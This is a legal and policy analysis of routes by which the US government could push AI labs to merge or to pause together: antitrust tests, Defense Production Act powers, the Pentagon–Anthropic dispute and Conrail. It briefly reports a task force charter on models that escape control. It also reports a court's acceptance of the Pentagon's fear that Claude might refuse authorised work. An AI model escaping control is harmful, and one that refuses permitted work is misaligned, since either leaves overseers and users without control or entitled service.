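On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) names the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

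The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These terms assume that the companies will remain separate, since each board would oversee its own lab.

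In October the White House presented a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter focuses on how companies should report security breaches and models that escape control, according to The News International. The government also has a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration's handling of new models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls the administration's responses "haphazard". The senators are political opponents of the president, but if they are even partly right, the government is not yet ready to manage a merged lab.

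In June Trump also said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's suggestion that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to public funds. A 5 per cent owner could share in the profits but, unlike China's government with the companies it controls, could not order a merger.

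Talk of a Manhattan Project can also be mistaken for a proposal to combine the labs. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a post quoted in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*, he was comparing the race with the wartime effort, and his department works with several competing labs. The administration has shown some willingness to threaten the labs. The Information reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has vowed export controls if they don't cooperate with the government. Other governments have used such threats to arrange mergers, but the administration has announced no plan to combine the labs.

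## Legal routes to a government-arranged merger of American AI labs

American law gives a president several ways to push AI labs into working together, but no clear power to make them merge without a new act of Congress. Even a merger the labs wanted could end up in court, because states and customers can challenge it after federal officials have allowed it.

### The concentration test

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it and publish guidelines on how they judge mergers. The 2023 guidelines, which the Trump administration kept when it took office, use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that is 10,000 for a monopoly.

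Suppose four labs each hold a quarter of the market. The index is

4 × 25² = 2,500

If two of them merge, it becomes

50² + 2 × 25² = 3,750

Under the guidelines, officials presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30 per cent of the market. This merger raises the index by 1,250 and creates a firm with half the market, so officials would presume it harmful under either test. The labs could still try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter the market.

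The result depends heavily on which firms count as competitors. To define a market, officials ask whether a firm that was the only seller of a group of products could profitably raise prices slightly or offer worse terms. If too many customers would switch to Chinese models that anyone can download, those models belong in the market too. Suppose that in this wider market the four labs have 12 per cent each and thirteen other suppliers have 4 per cent each.

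| Market | Index before | Two labs merge | All four merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four labs only | 2,500 | 3,750 | 10,000 |
| The four labs and thirteen others | 784 | 1,072 | 2,512 |

In the wider market, a merger of two labs raises no presumption of harm, but a single national project that absorbed all four labs would raise one under either market definition. The government might also define a narrower market, such as models approved for classified military work, which could have only two or three suppliers. Revenue shares would understate the importance of a lab whose best model is not yet on sale.

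### Who else can sue

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents. If neither agency goes to court, the companies may merge, but either agency can still sue later.

States and private plaintiffs can also sue under the Clayton Act, whatever the federal agencies decide. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that California could seek to break up a supermarket merger that the FTC had already approved with conditions. The Justice Department investigated a merger of two American door makers in 2012 and took no action, but a customer sued four years later and a court ordered the merged company to sell a factory. Not all such suits succeed. In 2020 a group of states lost a suit to stop the mobile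 phone company T-Mobile from merging with Sprint.

Even if the president had asked for a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, California's attorney general could challenge it, and a software company that expected to pay more for the labs' models could too.

### A merger that federal agencies let through

The easiest route for the government would be to encourage two labs to merge and then not object. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. It issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies that wanted to work together on medical supplies. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that neither merger review nor a business review letter rules out later enforcement, although a letter makes it much less likely.

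Official encouragement gives companies little protection from antitrust suits, as RCA's owners found when the government sued them in 1930. Ten years later the Supreme Court rejected this defence from oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price. The Court reasoned that even if officials had known and approved, only Congress could grant immunity.

The labs' owners would have to weigh this risk. Suppose they would gain $50 billion from a merger that survived but lose $150 billion if a court later broke up the merged company. They should refuse if they think the chance of a break-up is more than 25 per cent. A lab close to collapse would face less risk of a break-up, because merger law makes an exception for a failing firm that cannot reorganise in bankruptcy and has looked for a buyer that would harm competition less.

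### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 708 lets competing companies make "voluntary agreements" with some protection from antitrust law. The text in U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
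2. A senior official to whom the president delegates the work consults the Attorney General and the FTC, gets the Attorney General's approval to approach the industry, and issues rules for the process.
3. The companies negotiate at meetings that this official chairs and representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The official must have a full transcript made, and the public can usually attend unless the subject is confidential.
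4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General finds in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without one would not either.

The agreement lasts five years and is renewable, but the official or the Attorney General can end it at any time. A company that follows the rules and the terms of the agreement has a defence against antitrust suits under federal and state law. This makes section 708 much more useful than a friendly Justice Department, which cannot stop California or a customer from suing. The defence covers only what a company does to develop or carry out the agreement, and it fails if a plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

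The rest of section 708 makes it a poor reading to treat a contract to merge as a voluntary agreement, though a lawyer might argue for it. Participants have to be reasonably representative of their industry, keep records of their dealings and let officials inspect those records. They lose their protection for anything they do after the government ends the agreement. Four labs that had merged could not easily separate when the five years ran out. The Attorney General would also have to explain why the labs could not achieve the same purpose by sharing security information or computers while remaining separate.

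The government most recently used section 708 for munitions. President Trump made the required finding about a threat to national defence in a memorandum of 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Pentagon wants to discuss bottlenecks with groups of suppliers. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defence industry, said this would let them "work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*. He said 10 to 12 companies, for example, want to make solid rocket motors, and he would like to bring all such suppliers into one room. The Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge in the 1990s, but it is now trying to coordinate companies that stay separate.

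Most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress extended it from 30 September in a provision printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the president signed the law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. Four sections, including section 708, never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

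| Power | What it could do to the labs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title I: priority orders and allocation | Put government work first, and perhaps direct the use of computers | Expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it |
| Title III: loans, purchases and subsidies | Pay for facilities that a national project needs | Expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it |
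| Section 708: voluntary agreements | Protect approved cooperation between separate labs | Permanent |
| Section 721: review of foreign investment | Block a foreign buyer | Permanent |

A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the temporary powers to 2031. It would also limit Title I priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Agencies seem to expect a renewal. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule on procedures for Title I orders, was due for publication on 4 December, a week before those powers expire.

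### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use Title I of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract the previous July that prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree by the 27th or face an order under the Act.

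The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the act clearly lets the government go ahead of other customers for a company's existing products. Under Title I, the president can also require companies to accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

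Rozenshtein thinks the government would have an arguable case for demanding Claude without the contractual restrictions, since the model would be unchanged. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because the retrained model would look like a new product, and the Act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

An order to merge would stretch Title I much further than either demand. Title I lets the government direct contracts and resources, but not decide who owns a company. The closest it might come to a merger is an order allocating several labs' data-centre capacity to one project, which would pool their chips without transferring their shares or staff. Courts might well reject such a new use of a long-standing power, especially since the Supreme Court has become sceptical of officials who claim vast authority from ambiguous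 laws.

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was hard to call Claude a risk while claiming that national defence could not do without it.

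The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the San Francisco judge had found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Anthropic said it might seek further review of the September ruling.

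Under the Washington ruling, the government can cut a lab off from defence work for a security reason connected with government systems. That would be a weak reason for punishing a lab that refused to merge, because staying independent would not make its model less reliable. If an official had threatened to designate the lab unless it merged, its lawyers could use the threat as evidence of an improper motive, although the California ruling concerned punishment for speech and might not apply.

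The government may not need to win in court, though. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Other labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic lost the work rather than accept them. It could bear the loss more easily than Handley Page could in the 1960s because it had many private customers.

Export controls could do more damage because they affect sales to those customers. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export sensitive technology, and Congress has exempted most of the department's export decisions from ordinary court review. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration dropped it that May. A new rule could cost a lab far more than losing a Pentagon contract would. It would also hurt the government's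 plans to sell American AI abroad, so labs might doubt that it would last.

### What Congress could order

The president cannot fill the gaps in these laws by decree. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do this without authority from Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedures, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. This is a serious problem for Ackerman's idea of using the Act to nationalise the labs.

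Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Courts usually interpret this as market value. If Congress took a lab worth $300 billion without paying, as Ackerman proposes, the owners could sue for the full amount. Owners could also bring claims if a law merged the labs without nationalising them. For example, those who gave up a lab worth $300 billion for $250 billion of shares in the merged company would argue that the government owed them the other $50 billion.

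Congress has used both a light and a heavy version of this power. It used the light version in 1966, when the two professional American football leagues agreed to merge and a clause in a tax bill exempted their deal from antitrust law. The owners already wanted the merger, so Congress only had to permit it. A similar law for AI labs would remove the risk of later antitrust lawsuits but would not make a reluctant lab join.

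Conrail is the best American example of a consolidation ordered by statute. Penn Central, formed in 1968 when two rival railways merged, went bankrupt in 1970. Several other railways in the north-east also failed. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 created a public body to plan a new network from their lines and exempted steps that followed the plan from antitrust law. Conrail began running trains on 1 April 1976.

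Creditors argued that the Act took their property without fair payment. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, largely because the creditors could claim any shortfall from the government in another court. In 1980 the government agreed to pay about $2.1 billion for Penn Central's property. It also spent billions keeping Conrail running until looser regulation and the closure of many lines helped make the company profitable in the 1980s. The government sold its shares in 1987.

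Conrail shows that Congress can combine competing companies, settle the price later and still end up with a viable business. But the railways were bankrupt, so their owners had no profitable independent companies to defend, while healthy labs would have more to lose and more money to spend on lobbying. Conrail also didn't run its first trains until 27 months after the Act was signed, and several generations of AI models could become obsolete in that time.

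### Agreeing to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading labs to slow development together. Each lab would keep its owners, staff and models, so this would be an agreement between competitors rather than a merger. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits such agreements if they restrain trade. If the labs instead merged, and the merger passed antitrust review, the combined company would generally be freer to slow its research, because a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries cannot conspire with one another under Section 1.

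Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as deals between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pause could fall into this category because the labs would be agreeing when not to develop or sell products. A pause that each lab chose for itself would raise little concern. An arrangement in which each lab signed a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work.

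Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more credible, but they also help prove that an agreement exists. Courts may also reject safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers would still have to weigh years of litigation and triple damages. If a court found that a slowdown had cost each of 20 million subscribers $10, the labs would owe $600 million.

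On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, subscribers to the labs' services filed a suit in California accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the suit relies heavily on public statements of support that the other labs' leaders made the day the essay appeared. The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption. They may find it hardest to prove that the leaders made an agreement rather than just expressed similar opinions in public.

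Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety discussions. OpenAI's Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

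The administration was also hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while also asking for antitrust exemptions. By October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, since the current leaders would gain if a pause also held back newer rivals, but it doesn't address the labs' complaint that a lab that slows down alone may lose its place.

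Experts disagree about whether the labs need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel in November, with one possible answer being that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Felstead opposes a general exemption but wants clearer guidance on pauses. The Justice Department and the FTC could include this in the advice on competitor collaboration they have been reviewing since February. He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require every lab to stop when its models reach specified danger thresholds, because labs that stop to obey a law are not conspiring.

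A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would not stop subscribers or states from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect an approved pause against those suits without a new law. The president would first have to find a possible threat to national defence, and the Attorney General would have to conclude that nothing less restrictive would work. Trump found such a threat in the case of munitions, where the aim was to increase production, but he has publicly rejected calls to restrain AI.
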